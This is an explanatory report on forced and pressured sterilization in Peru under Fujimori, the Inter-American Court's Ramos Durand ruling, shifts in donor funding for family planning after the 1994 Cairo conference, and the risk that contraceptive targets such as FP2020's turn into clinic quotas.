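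These figures do not show how many women felt pressured. Many Indian women have two children by their mid-twenties and want no more, and sterilization suits them. But for most of the period since 1996, public clinics offered few other methods, and the government did not add contraceptive injections until 2017. Only about 62 percent of people using a modern method said anyone had told them about its side effects. A woman may want the operation without knowing what other methods she could have used.

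### Peru's campaign

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, who had shut down Congress in 1992, took up women's rights in 1995. At his second inauguration that July, he promised poor families access to contraception and said that Peruvian women should be in charge of their own destiny. He repeated the message in September at the UN women's conference in Beijing, where he criticized the Catholic Church for standing in the way.

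Many Peruvian feminists were pleased, because they had argued for years that public clinics should offer contraception. Some of their organizations joined an official committee to follow up on the Cairo agreement. The political scientist Christina Ewig later described what followed as the hijacking of global feminism.

In February 1996 Peru's health ministry approved the National Programme of Reproductive Health and Family Planning. *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2025), a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in the region, describes how the programme worked. One goal was for every patient who gave birth or was treated for an abortion in a health facility to receive counselling and leave with a contraceptive method. The ministry also set numerical goals for sterilization, and the minister reported on them directly to President Fujimori.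 In July 1997 he wrote that "production" had kept rising, and that the pace had to hold until November because December was a slow month. In another letter he told Fujimori that he was hiring midwives for the areas with the most "cultural resistance".

Managers passed these goals on to their staff. In Huancavelica, one of the poorest regions, a ministry notice required permanent employees to recruit two sterilization patients a month and other staff to recruit three. It said there was no fee because the work was compulsory, but offered prizes for the best health centres, including one for recruiting without a car. In October 1997, a memorandum from the northern region of Piura ordered an employee to bring in two patients that month or lose the contract.

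Piura's health department had ordered a much larger drive that July, according to Crónica Viva's *Las esterilizaciones forzadas fueron parte de la política fujimorista durante la dictadura* (2026). One small clinic with a single operating theatre was to perform 250 sterilizations in four days. The anaesthetist Rogelio Del Carmen said this meant 62 a day instead of the usual two. He and 11 other doctors complained to the public prosecutors. Officials called them to a meeting with the health minister and offered them legal protection if anything went wrong. When the doctors still refused, the officials found others to do the work.

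During that drive, Celia Ramos Durand was dying in a hospital in Piura. She was 34, with three daughters aged 10, 8 and 5. In June she had gone to her village health post for dental treatment, and nurses then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to have her tubes tied. According to the Court's official summary (2026), she signed a form on 1 July and had the operation two days later. Staff had turned the health post into a temporary operating theatre, without the equipment or drugs for an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction during surgery and died on 22 July. The state paid her hospital and funeral costs, and nobody performed an autopsy.

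Peru's health ministry later defended its goals in the terms of the Cairo conference. In March 1998 it told the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the state, that it had estimated the goals from unmet demand for contraception. It denied that they were quotas for particular clinics or employees, or that staff faced dismissal for missing them. The orders from Huancavelica and Piura contradict that denial. But the ministry may have estimated the goals from unmet demand, as it said. If so, it had followed Steven Sinding's advice, and its managers had then divided the national number among nurses.

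### How many operations were forced

The most common figure for the programme, more than 300,000 sterilizations, comes from an inquiry by Peru's Congress that counted 314,605 women and 24,563 men. Other totals are lower, probably because they cover fewer years. *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru*, from the Center for Reproductive Rights, the American legal group that represented Ramos's family, gives a figure of over 272,000 tubal ligations between 1996 and 2001. All of these figures count operations, whether or not the patient wanted them. Counts of documented or probable victims are far smaller.

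| What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|
| Women sterilized, by Congress's count | 314,605 |
| Women sterilized from 1996 to 1998, by the Ombudsman's count | 217,446 |
| Women forcibly sterilized, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights | almost 7,000 |
| Women with serious injuries in the prosecutors' 2026 case | 4,172 |
| Complaints about sterilization in the Ombudsman's second report | 141 |

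Journalists and activists often confuse the total number of sterilizations with the number that were forced. Jara (2026), for example, writes in *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* that the government sterilized more than 300,000 women without their consent. Some of those women had asked for the operation, and until 1995 many of them could not have had it in a public hospital. But the smaller counts include only women whom investigators could identify, mostly years later and often in remote villages. The true number of forced operations is probably well above 7,000, but nobody knows by how much.

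Medical records are not enough to establish whether each woman consented. The Center for Reproductive Rights reports that consent forms were missing or incomplete for 59 percent of the operations, but a woman could have agreed without a form. A signed form does not prove consent either. Ramos signed one, but the Court found that staff had pressured her into signing and had not told her about the risks or alternatives.

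The Ombudsman's investigators interviewed 56 women, and 35 said they had signed an authorization. Two of the 35 signed after the operation, and six signed under pressure or without knowing what the document was. When staff gave one woman the anaesthetic, she thought they were taking samples for a test. About a third of the 56 felt the method had been imposed on them, in some cases because the clinic offered nothing else. We cannot apply that share to all the women in the programme, because the investigators were looking into complaints.

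### Exposure and lost trust

Newspapers reported on the quotas early. In July 1996, after a document about rewards for sterilizations became public, the health minister promised an internal inquiry and punishment for anyone responsible, but little changed. In December 1997 *La República* and *El Comercio* published testimony from women about sterilization in exchange for food. Some described nurses who waited for them at country fairs and cut the food aid of those who refused. *A Decade After Cairo* (Nair, Kirbat and Sexton 2004) reports that in some Andean towns health workers turned to intimidation after offers of food and clothing had failed.

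By then several groups were collecting evidence. The feminist lawyer Giulia Tamayo had gathered testimony in the villages for CLADEM, a Latin American women's rights network, which published much of the documentary evidence in 1999. The Catholic bishops, who opposed the whole programme, wrote their own report. Some feminists hesitated to join in because they feared the Church would use the scandal against contraception. After Fujimori fell in 2000, conservative health ministers did restrict contraceptives.

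The Ombudsman, Jorge Santistevan, had the most effect on the rules. In January 1998 he recommended ending campaigns that promoted only sterilization, as well as recruitment quotas for staff. He asked the ministry to measure instead how many patients had received full information. He could not give the ministry orders, but he could cite Peruvian law, which protected the right to choose a contraceptive method. The ministry accepted most of his recommendations. It required two counselling sessions and a wait of at least 72 hours before surgery, and in 1999 it banned all forms of pressure.

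Female sterilizations in Peru rose from 81,762 in 1996 to 109,689 in 1997, then fell to 25,995 in 1998. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights still heard reports of forced sterilization after the reforms. But a fall of three-quarters in one year is strong evidence that exposing the abuses helped curb them, and that patient demand had not driven the earlier numbers.

Foreign pressure also helped. The United States was a major donor to family planning in Peru, and abortion opponents in its Congress held hearings on the abuses in February 1998. That October, Congress passed the Tiahrt amendment, which bars family planning projects with American funding from setting quotas for staff, paying people to accept contraception or withholding benefits from those who refuse. The amendment made the rule against quotas, previously only a recommendation, binding on these projects.

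The scandal also discouraged people from using health services. In *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services* (2022), Gianmarco León-Ciliotta, Dijana Zejcirovic and Fernando Fernandez compared districts where investigators had found illegal sterilizations with other districts, before and after the news came out. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opened after the disclosure measures its effect. In the affected districts, women used less contraception and less care during pregnancy and childbirth, people used medical services less in general, and children's health suffered. The effects lasted for at least 17 years.

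Some of the fall in contraceptive use may have happened because the ministry was cutting back its campaign at the same time, probably most in the places where it had pushed hardest. The cutbacks would not explain why pregnant women avoided clinics. The finding resembles the fall in vaccination that Pelras and Renk traced to sterilization during India's Emergency, although in Peru the measured harm followed the news as well as the operations. Withholding the news might have protected trust in the clinics for a while, but it would also have let the quotas continue.

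### The case against the Peruvian state

Peru's prosecutors have repeatedly opened and closed the sterilization cases for almost thirty years. Ramos's husband filed a complaint three days after she died, and prosecutors shelved it within five months. In 2003 the government admitted responsibility for the death of another woman, María Mamérita Mestanza, in a settlement before the Inter-American Commission. In 2009 prosecutors closed 2,074 complaints because too much time had passed. They later reopened the investigation, and a judge began proceedings against Fujimori and several of his ministers, but the Supreme Court annulled the judge's decision in December 2023. Fujimori died in September 2024 without standing trial for the sterilizations.

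Women had more success abroad. In October 2024 the UN committee on discrimination against women found that Peru's sterilization policy had violated women's rights. On 25 November 2025 the Inter-American Court ruled on Ramos's death. When the judgment was made public in March 2026, Newsday (2026) called it the Court's first on forced sterilizations in Peru.

The judges found that the sterilizations were a state policy, "organized and directed from the highest levels", and that officials had aimed it mainly at poor, rural and indigenous women. Fujimori's daughter Keiko, who leads the party Fuerza Popular, had blamed individual doctors. The Court ordered Peru to investigate Ramos's death, compensate her family, apologize publicly, improve its rules on consent and create a reparations policy for the other victims. According to Santana Sánchez (2026), in *What Happens When Transitional Justice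 Leaves Victims of Reproductive Violence Behind?*, it was the first court to use the term "reproductive violence".

The family's lawyers had asked the judges to decide whether the sterilizations were crimes against humanity. The judges declined, but called them a gross violation of human rights. Santana Sánchez explains that under the Court's case law this is enough to rule out any time limit on prosecution. Mantilla (2026), in *Treinta años esperando justicia*, quotes the Court's ruling that Peru may not use amnesties or time limits to block the investigation and punishment of those responsible.

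But Peru's Congress had already passed Law 32107, which Fuerza Popular promoted in 2024 and which sets time limits on prosecuting crimes against humanity committed before July 2002. Some judges refused to apply it in the sterilization case, and in June 2026 Crónica Viva reported that five of them were facing disciplinary scrutiny.

On 21 October 2026 CEJIL, which represents Ramos's family, warned in *Organizaciones alertan de impunidad contra más de 4 mil víctimas* (2026) that the deadline for the latest preliminary investigation had passed without a decision. The prosecutor Jesús Dávila Rojas closed the case the next day. His evidence covered 4,172 women with serious injuries, five women who had died, and 52 suspects, including a former health minister who is now a senator. Jara reports that the file ran to 6,100 pages and covered 22 of Peru's 24 departments. The prosecutor accepted that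 surgeons had operated without free and informed consent and that there were grounds for calling this a crime against humanity, but he closed the case because of the time limit on prosecution. El Espectador's *Fiscalía archivó investigación de esterilización forzada en Perú por ley del fujimorismo* (2026) reported that he felt bound by Peruvian case law on crimes from before 2002.

Lawyers for the victims are now trying to reopen the case in Peru, according to Bianchi's *Esterilizaciones forzadas* (2026). CEJIL has also gone back to the Inter-American Court, which can demand an explanation from Peru, hold a hearing or issue a new order. Amnesty International USA condemned the closure of the case in a statement of 4 November, *Peru* (2026).

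The victims have the stronger legal argument, but the order to investigate is narrower than some of their supporters suggest. It concerns Ramos's death and does not expressly cover the other 4,172 women. It does cover the people indirectly responsible for her death, though, and prosecutors can hardly investigate them without investigating the programme they ran. The Court has no police to enforce its order, and Peru has made it riskier to ask for the Court's help. A 2025 law lets the government punish organizations that use foreign aid to pay for legal action against the state. The judges ordered Peru not to use the law against the group that had brought Ramos's case.

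### When the promises were kept

Staff in both countries had good rules on paper. Peru had a consent form throughout most of the campaign, but when the Ombudsman's investigators checked 90 operations from that time, they found the right form in 19 cases and a complete one in 11. Nurses knew that their managers would count only patients, not forms. Indian health workers were in much the same position after 1996. The ministry had stopped setting targets, but districts still compared totals and paid fees for each operation.

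The campaign in Peru grew and collapsed quickly because it depended on a single chain of command. The president wanted sterilizations, and workers on short contracts could not easily refuse. When the ministry changed its policy, the numbers fell within months. India's system produced no drive as sudden as Peru's, but it was much harder to stop. The central government could not bring the numbers down as quickly in 1996 because states and districts had their own reasons to keep counting sterilizations.

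Press reports worked best when officials had something to lose. Madhya Pradesh's leaders faced voters and an existing Supreme Court ruling, and they dropped their order within days. Fujimori's government ignored the reports of 1996 and gave way only in 1998, when the Ombudsman, the Church, feminist lawyers and an important donor were all pressing it. Most of them were not particularly committed to the Cairo agreement, and the bishops had opposed much of it.

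The courts acted too late to prevent much of the harm. The Devika Biswas petition was already before India's Supreme Court when the women died at Bilaspur, and Ramos's daughters were adults by the time they won their case. The Indian judges could still make future illegal orders easier to challenge. In Peru, Congress showed that a determined legislature can obstruct even an international judgment.

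Nair and colleagues blame the spending cuts and market reforms that weakened public health services while governments were promising reproductive rights. This helps explain India's sterilization camps, which exist partly because rural clinics have no surgeon of their own, so a visiting surgeon has to operate on everyone in a day. It explains less about the campaign in Piura, Peru, where the government had the money to hire extra staff and threatened to fire those who recruited too few women.

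Peru offers the best evidence for Senderowicz and Nandagiri's doubts about population goals, because officials there almost immediately turned a goal they had justified by unmet need into quotas. Brown and Hardee can reply that those officials broke the Cairo rule, and that birth rates kept falling after Peru dropped the quotas. Peruvian women had about 3.5 children each in the mid-1990s and about 2.6 by 2009, a decade after the campaign ended.

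## What happened to the money after 1994

The wider health services promised at Cairo required funding, whereas a government could abolish a quota at no cost. Governments had agreed that the services would cost $17 billion in 2000, with a third to come from donors. UNFPA tracked the spending with a Dutch demographic institute, which sent donors a questionnaire every year and sorted their answers into the four parts of the Cairo budget.

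By this count, family planning's share of donors' spending fell from 55 percent in 1995 to 7 percent in 2005. Donors spent about as much on family planning in 2002 ($725 million) as in 1995 ($723 million), but its share fell to 23 percent over those years, mainly because spending on AIDS grew elevenfold.

The amounts below are in millions of dollars, are not adjusted for inflation, and exclude research. They come from a UNFPA brochure and UNFPA's *Financial Resource Flows for Population Activities in 2011*.

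| Year | Family planning | Other reproductive health | AIDS and other sexually transmitted diseases | Family planning's share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 723 | 237 | 118 | 55% |
| 2000 | 518 | 516 | 575 | 29% |
| 2002 | 725 | 782 | 1,339 | 23% |
| 2003 | 405 | 1,091 | 1,862 | 11% |
| 2006 | 394 | 1,478 | 5,102 | 5% |
| 2011 | 993 | 2,648 | 7,971 | 8% |

After 2002 the dollar amount fell too, to a low of $393.5 million in 2006, and then recovered to almost $1.2 billion in 2012, according to UNFPA. That was a record, but only 9 percent of the total.

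### Where donors filed their spending

UNFPA asked donors in its questionnaire to report their spending on family planning and reproductive health separately. Many had no records that would let them do so, because they had been told at the 1994 Cairo conference to stop funding the two separately. For example, a donor might pay for a clinic where the same nurse examined pregnant women in the morning and gave contraceptive injections in the afternoon, and would then have to divide that money between the two categories.

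Suzanne Petroni had filled in the questionnaire for both the American government and a foundation. In Petroni, Bongaarts and Sinding's *The Decline in Funding for Family Planning* (2009), an exchange of letters in a journal, she argued that the categories had produced dubious claims of a decline. Britain, Sweden and Norway each reported spending nothing on family planning in 2005, although all three paid for it within larger health programmes.

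The yearly figures support her. Between 2002 and 2003, funding for family planning fell by $320 million and funding for reproductive health rose by $309 million, as we would expect if donors had reported the same services under a different category. The 2006 low is also doubtful, because UNFPA counted British family planning as reproductive health from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 Britain changed its accounting, and the family planning total rose by $242 million.

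John Bongaarts, a demographer at the Population Council, and Steven Sinding replied that family planning spending fell from $842 million in 1995 to $718 million in 2007, after adjusting for inflation, if half of all reproductive health money paid for contraception. UNFPA later revised its 2007 data, and the same method now gives about $860 million in 1995 dollars, a slight rise. If only a third of the reproductive health money went to contraception, spending fell by about 14 percent. Nobody knows the true proportion, so spending may have risen or fallen. Spending per woman probably fell, since poorer countries had many more women of childbearing age by 2007.

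### Measured against Cairo's budget

Donors fell far short of their first target. According to the United Nations (2004), aid stayed near $2 billion a year until 1999 and reached $2.6 billion in 2000, 46 percent of the $5.7 billion they had promised. The shortfall was worse for family planning. Donors spent $518 million on it in 2000, when a third of the Cairo estimate would have been $3.4 billion.

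In 2005 donors gave $7.3 billion against a target of $6.1 billion, but most of that money went to AIDS. UNFPA had counted AIDS treatment since its 1999 survey, while the Cairo estimate covered only prevention. In 2009 UNFPA recalculated the budget to include treatment, which raised it to $68.2 billion for 2012. Donors gave $11.4 billion that year, about half of a one-third share. *Is UNFPA Throwing Out the Baby With the Bathwater?*, by PAI, the advocacy group once called the Population Crisis Committee, puts the proportion lower, at 37 percent of what donors were obliged to give.

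The developing countries' own share of the Cairo target for 2000 was about $11.3 billion. The United Nations' *The flow of financial resources* (2002) estimated that their governments and charities had spent $8.6 billion in 1999. By 2011 the estimate was $54.7 billion, far more than the Cairo target, but patients paid $34.4 billion of it themselves. UNFPA guessed that last figure by assuming that people pay the same proportion of reproductive health costs as of health care costs in general.

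UNFPA attributed much of the increase in 2011 to new data and to a large sum that China reported for family planning. China was still enforcing its one-child policy, so some of the money counted towards Cairo's goals may have paid for practices the Cairo conference had rejected. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest birth rates of any region, but 95 percent of its domestic spending went to AIDS. That left roughly $350 million for everything else and made the region's family planning programmes especially dependent on donors.

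### The missing millennium goal

In September 2000 world leaders met at the UN to set priorities for the new century, and officials turned their declaration into eight Millennium Development Goals for 2015. The goals included reducing poverty, child deaths, deaths in childbirth and AIDS, and expanding schooling, but not the Cairo conference's aim of making reproductive health care available to everyone by 2015. In the original list of indicators, contraception appeared only under AIDS, as a measure of condom use.

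Potts explains that population and family planning seemed too controversial to include in the UN's goals. Governments had already fought over both at Cairo, and the UN wanted ones that everybody could accept. The omission mattered because donors and ministries reported their progress against the goals. Ministers could show a result from buying AIDS drugs, but they had to argue that contraceptives would eventually reduce deaths in childbirth.

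Thoraya Obaid, who ran UNFPA, made that argument. Inter Press Service reported her saying that access to family planning alone would reduce maternal deaths by 20 to 35 percent. Governments endorsed universal access to reproductive health at a UN summit in 2005. In 2007, halfway through the fifteen years set for the goals, the UN added it as a second target under the goal on maternal health, and contraceptive use and unmet need became official measures of progress.

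Sinding considers the omission the clearest sign of how much status family planning had lost. He finds it "unimaginable" that anyone would have left family planning out of a similar list in 1975 or 1980. He is probably right about that loss, but the omission hurt both sides of the Cairo alliance, since the goals left out feminists' priority, reproductive health, as well as the contraception that population planners wanted.

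### The charge against Cairo

In 2016, Sinding thought that family planning had lost government support because of Cairo, as he had feared it would. Politicians had paid for contraceptives because they feared population growth, and after 1994 the field's own leaders told them that slowing it was not the goal. He concluded that the reformers had "inadvertently set in motion a retrenchment" that harmed women's health, and he called the years from 1994 to about 2008 dark ones for family planning.

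Potts agrees that Cairo shifted attention away from contraception, and believes some of this was deliberate. He quotes Joan Dunlop of the International Women's Health Coalition, who told an interviewer that her side wanted to redirect the "huge streams of money" going into contraceptive development. Potts says that money had never exceeded $15 million a year, while the services women needed would cost billions. He believes the reformers weakened the one programme that had a budget and got little in exchange.

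If this account is correct, women were harmed. A ministry's broader definition of health does not help a woman who wants no more children if her clinic has run out of pills. Bongaarts and Sinding made the same complaint about integrated services, which often neglected contraception in practice.

Potts and Sinding both point to causes besides Cairo. Sinding says that governments grasped the scale of the AIDS epidemic at almost the same time, and Potts adds religious conservatism and tired donors. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered.

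### What else reduced the money

The timing of the first cut points to American abortion politics. In August 1994, just before the conference, Congress approved nearly $580 million for the next financial year, according to PAI's *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance*. Republicans won control of Congress that November. Funding fell from $542 million to $356 million in the following year's budget, according to the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organization that supports abortion rights. Its figures cover a narrower part of the programme than PAI's. Congress also released the money in monthly instalments. It wanted to make President Clinton restore Reagan's abortion rule.

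UNFPA's figure for family planning funding worldwide fell by $164 million between 1995 and 1996, close to the size of the American cut. Some of the drop may have been relabelling, because reproductive health spending doubled that year. AIDS cannot have been the main cause, since donors spent only $242 million on it in 1996. In *Making the Case for U.S. International Family Planning Assistance*, five former heads of USAID's population programme wrote that the programme's funding had declined in real terms since 1995, while demand had grown.

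AIDS is a better explanation for the years after 2002, when spending on the disease rose from $1.3 billion to $4.9 billion in three years. Most of this must have been new money, because the entire 2002 family planning budget would have covered only 15 percent of AIDS spending in 2005. But AIDS programmes could also draw nurses, managers and ministers' attention away from family planning, and the UN's accounts don't record this.

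Falling birth rates in Asia and Latin America gave donors another reason to lose interest, because the work there could seem nearly finished. This does not explain why donors failed to do more in sub-Saharan Africa, where the Guttmacher Institute reported in 2000 that unmet need for contraception was still rising.

In 1999 Ford and Rockefeller were among the five biggest private funders of population work. By 2011 neither was, and the Gates Foundation supplied 82 percent of all foundation money, which made private funding depend heavily on one organization's priorities. It is hard to know whether foundations as a group moved away from contraception, because several of the large ones did not report to UNFPA's survey, as Petroni pointed out.

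American funding recovered after Barack Obama became president, reaching $715 million in the 2010 financial year, according to KFF's *U.S. Funding for International Family Planning & Reproductive Health*. The field was still using the language of Cairo, so that language cannot have made a recovery impossible. But Sinding could answer that the British government and the Gates Foundation revived interest by putting contraception itself first again, especially at the London summit of 2012.

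### Stalled birth rates in Africa

Potts names Kenya as a country where fertility stopped falling once budgets shrank. If a lack of services caused such stalls, unwanted births should have risen. Bongaarts tested this in a 2006 study of seven countries where fertility had stalled in the 1990s, including Kenya and Ghana. He found no significant rise in unwanted births or unmet need, and concluded that access to contraception had not worsened much. The number of children women wanted had stopped or nearly stopped falling. These findings count against the funding explanation, especially since Bongaarts was himself among those complaining about funding.

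In 2019 the demographers Endale Kebede, Anne Goujon and Wolfgang Lutz offered a different cause. They combined surveys from 18 African countries, covering about 670,000 women, and found that progress in girls' schooling had faltered after the economic and political turmoil that followed independence. Girls who missed school in the 1980s were having children around 2000, and women with less schooling tend to have more children. They estimated that without this disruption, women would have had up to half a child fewer on average in 2010.

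These studies weaken the claim that falling budgets explain the stalls, although they did not directly test the effect of the Cairo agreement or of aid budgets. They do not show that the money was unimportant, because more of it would have helped women who already wanted contraception.

The US political dispute over abortion and the rush to treat AIDS fit the timing of the funding losses better than the change in language does. The reframing probably did some less visible damage by encouraging donors to put family planning inside larger health budgets, where they could neglect it without announcing a cut.

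### The American withdrawal

The record funding of 2012 depended on very few governments. According to UNFPA's *Financing the ICPD Programme of Action* (2014), donor governments reported $711 million for family planning that year, including $482 million from the United States and $174 million from Britain. Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland reported nothing in that category.

UNFPA's series stops there because the fund put the project on hold. KFF has since published a separate count of donor governments' aid, but it classifies spending differently, so we cannot simply join the two. FP2030, the partnership that grew out of the London summit, reports in *Donor Government Assistance for Family Planning in 2015* (2023) that direct aid was $1.3 billion in 2015 by KFF's method. That was 6 percent less than in 2014, mostly because the dollar had strengthened.

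In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze foreign aid. It then exempted life-saving humanitarian work but explicitly excluded family planning from the exemption, and it closed USAID in July. KFF published *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2025* (2026) on 2 December 2026. The next day, EconoTimes' *Global Family-Planning Aid Fell 43% as U.S. Support Slumped in 2025* (2026) reported that funding had fallen from $1.36 billion in 2024 to $775 million in 2025, the lowest since 2012. The United States contributed $24 million, or 3 percent of the 2025 total. Congress had been setting aside about $600 million a year, so the American withdrawal probably accounts for nearly all of the fall.

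In 2025 the administration also cancelled grants to UNFPA worth about $335 million, mostly for humanitarian work, and used the Kemp-Kasten law on coercion to refuse any new funding. In January 2026 it listed UNFPA among 66 international organizations that the United States would leave.

FP2030 estimated in an earlier report that donor governments supplied about a third of all family planning money in low- and lower-middle-income countries. If that still held in 2024, the fall in aid removed about 14 percent of the total, and a much larger share in countries whose governments pay for little themselves. The journalist Ana Puentes reported in *The Trump‑blocked contraceptives that never reached Kenya* (2026) that millions of pills, IUDs and condoms meant for African countries had been stuck in a Belgian warehouse after USAID closed. She met women in Nairobi who should have received them and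 had no alternative.

The effect on pregnancies and deaths is harder to measure. The Guttmacher Institute estimated in early 2025 that American aid paid for the contraception of about 47.6 million women and couples a year. After the cuts, it returned to the subject in *No Longer Just the Numbers* (2026). Estimates of this kind usually come from a model. In its 2000 analysis, the institute assumed that 68 of every 100 women using no method would become pregnant within a year, compared with 13 of every 100 using a modern one. Such a model is difficult to apply to a cut because it is hard to know how many women will go without contraception. Some will buy pills from a shop, and some governments will make up part of the loss. Household surveys would be the best check, but USAID had paid for the main ones in poor countries and cancelled that contract too.

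### Did the language of rights protect the field?

Following the Cairo rule against birth quotas gave UNFPA very little protection in Washington. By 2002 it was working in 32 Chinese counties on condition that local officials gave up quotas. A State Department team visiting China found no evidence that UNFPA had knowingly supported coercion, but President George W. Bush's administration suspended its funding that July under the Kemp-Kasten law (Congressional Research Service, 2006). *Population Assistance and Family Planning Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2005) puts UNFPA's loss at $93 million over three years.

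Reagan had already cut off the fund's money in 1985, when supporters still justified family planning as a way to slow population growth. Both times, opponents objected to abortion and to any connection with China, and neither the old justification nor the new one addressed those objections. The Cairo conference may even have made the field easier to attack by listing abortion, where legal, among reproductive health services.

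The limited protection this funding had came from supporters in Congress. According to PAI's *Cents and Sensibility*, they voted for more than President Bush requested and kept direct family planning aid above $400 million a year. This protection fails if the president declines to spend the money. In *Trump Administration Signals Intent to Bypass Congress*, the advocacy group Public Citizen interprets a budget document as a plan to withhold money Congress has approved for family planning.

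Other governments gave about $750 million in 2025, apparently not much less than the year before. Many had adopted the language of reproductive rights, which may have helped sustain their funding. But most also face weaker anti-abortion movements than the United States does, which could explain their continued funding equally well.

New funders are now replacing a little of the American money. Think Global Health's *Learning from History's Mistakes on Contraception* urges them to keep paying for comprehensive services instead of relying on metrics alone. A funder with less to spend will want proof of results, and the number of women using contraception is much easier to report than whether each chose it freely.

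## Contraceptive goals and pressure on women since 2012

On 11 July 2012 the British government and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held a summit in London to revive interest in contraception. Donors, drug companies and poorer countries promised $4.6 billion over eight years, including $2 billion from the poorer countries themselves. They also endorsed a goal that, by 2020, another 120 million women and girls in the world's 69 poorest countries would be using modern contraception, such as pills, injections, IUDs or sterilization.

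Many people who welcomed the money worried about the goal. Governments had agreed at Cairo not to give health workers client quotas. *London Summit Puts Family Planning Back on the Agenda* (Cohen, 2012) reports that early plans for the summit contained a lot about metrics and little about women's rights. Françoise Girard ran the International Women's Health Coalition, which had prepared the feminist strategy for Cairo. She said that targets and incentives for doctors would lead to "coercion of women, plain and simple". The organizers then added much more about rights to their statements, and Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, told the summit that nobody was talking about "Western imposed population control".

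### Counting to 120 million

Before the summit, the Guttmacher Institute and UNFPA had estimated that 222 million women in developing countries wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using a modern method. Cohen describes the goal as reaching 120 million of them. Win Brown and others who worked on the number wrote in *Developing the "120 by 20" goal for the Global FP2020 Initiative* (2014) that the first test of success would be whether the world reached the goal, but that its purpose mattered more.

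Family Planning 2020 (FP2020), the partnership that grew out of the summit, estimated the share of women using modern contraception, mostly from household surveys. It multiplied this share by the number of women of childbearing age and subtracted the total for 2012. It did not count the women whose needs it had met. With this method, a country could gain users through population growth alone. For example, if 30 percent of women used modern contraception and the number of women grew from 10 million to 12 million, the number of users would rise from 3 million to 3.6 million, and FP2020 would record 600,000 additional users.

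FP2020 also re-estimated the starting figure, the number of users in 2012, every year, because surveys often appear a year or more after the interviews. The organizers put it at 258 million at the time of the summit, and by 2017 FP2020 had raised it to 270.5 million. FP2020's *Technical Brief* (2019) reasonably defends these revisions, because an error in the starting figure becomes an error in the gain. But a chart in the brief shows 62.3 million additional users by 2019, while FP2020 (2019) gave 53 million in its progress report for the same year.

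Even the higher figure was only about half the goal, with a year to go. The number of users had risen by about a fifth since 2012, but the share of women using modern contraception had risen by only a little over two percentage points, so much of the gain probably came from growth in the number of women. In eastern and southern Africa, the share rose by seven points. According to Devex's *Family Planning 2020 looks toward next chapter*, the gain was still nearly 30 percent more than past trends would have produced. That implies past trends would have added about 41 million users by 2019, so the goal required well over twice the usual pace. Cahill, Sonneveldt and colleagues (2018), in *Modern contraceptive use, unmet need, and demand satisfied among women*, had already judged the goal "overly ambitious", although 61 percent of the countries that had made commitments were beating expectations.

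FP2020 missed this goal, but critics of numerical goals have little reason to be reassured by that. Officials have more reason to pressure women to use contraception when a goal is far above what women are likely to choose than when it is modest.

FP2020's successor, FP2030, set no worldwide total and let governments choose their own goals. In its guidance, FP2030 (2023) warns that a goal set too high or too low can harm motivation, and suggests starting from the country's past trend. This is better than asking 69 countries to double their pace. But the guidance still measures progress by the share of women using modern contraception, and a government can still divide its national goal among districts and clinics.

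### From a national goal to a clinic's quota

Several years before she and Rishita Nandagiri critiqued the Cairo agreement, Leigh Senderowicz investigated what such goals meant for patients. *I was obligated to accept* (2019) examines a sub-Saharan African country that many in the field considered a model. Senderowicz withheld the country's name so that donors would not punish its programme. In 2017 her team interviewed 49 women aged 15 to 49, about half in a city and half in a rural area. The team chose women who varied in age, religion, schooling and family size, and 29 were using contraception.

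According to three health officials, planners divided the national goal among regions, then districts, then individual health centres. A district supervisor said each centre had "a certain quota" at the start of the year, which he compared with its results. He did not punish staff who fell short, but districts competed informally for the best numbers and gave out small prizes such as T-shirts. Another official said the targets emphasized long-acting methods above all. Some clinic registers had no space to record a woman who listened to the advice and declined, so a nurse got credit for the conversation only if the woman accepted a method.

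Indian and Peruvian officials had earlier turned national goals into quotas in much the same way, but they enforced the quotas by threatening workers' pay and jobs. The later system was milder, but it still broke the Cairo rule against imposing quotas on providers. FP2020 had described its goal as voluntary, but a district office could still divide it into quotas.

The women described different kinds of pressure. Most had heard about only three methods, all hormonal: pills, injections and implants. Carol, who had given birth by caesarean section, said health workers told her that she must use the injection and wait four or five years before having another child. The World Health Organization recommends waiting at least two years and does not prescribe a particular method. When Cindy declined contraception at a check-up 45 days after giving birth, the nurses hinted that they might not help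 her if she had problems later. Elizabeth wanted to stop her injections and have a child, but a midwife warned that her husband might throw them both out.

Jessica said that staff had given her an implant "by force" after she delivered her tenth child. Nancy, who was 18, said that a health officer had put an implant into her sister-in-law, who had HIV, without telling her. According to Nancy, he told the woman's father-in-law instead, and everyone in the household knew except the woman herself.

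Only one of the 49 women said a health worker had refused her contraception. Sarah had one child and wanted to wait before having another, but the provider thought she had too few children to start using contraception. Family planning researchers usually worry more about refusals like this, particularly for unmarried girls. The women said clinics now gave contraceptives to everyone, an achievement for a programme that Senderowicz otherwise criticizes.

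The study shows that pressure occurred in a well-regarded programme, but not how common it was, because the team did not select women at random. Senderowicz also did not compare the country with one that had no targets. The officials' accounts establish that staff had a motive to press women, but the nurse who advised Carol may simply have believed her own advice. Senderowicz points out that the nurse's motive makes little difference to the patient. It does affect the remedy, because better training would correct a mistaken nurse, while a nurse with a quota needs different instructions from her supervisor.

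Some women accepted the pressure because they trusted the staff. Others stayed away, and Regina said her sister had skipped the 45-day check-up to avoid being pressured. Women who skip the check-up miss an examination unrelated to contraception.

### Getting an implant out

An implant consists of one or two small rods that a health worker places under the skin of the upper arm, where they release a hormone for several years. In the year after the summit, manufacturers agreed to lower the prices of the main brands. This helped women who wanted a method that nobody else could easily find. FP2020's *Partnership in Action 2012-2013* (2013) describes women in a Nigerian village who hid their contraceptives in a tree near the river because their husbands would have been furious. When a project brought running water to the village, the women lost their excuse for walking to the river, so they vandalized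 the pipes.

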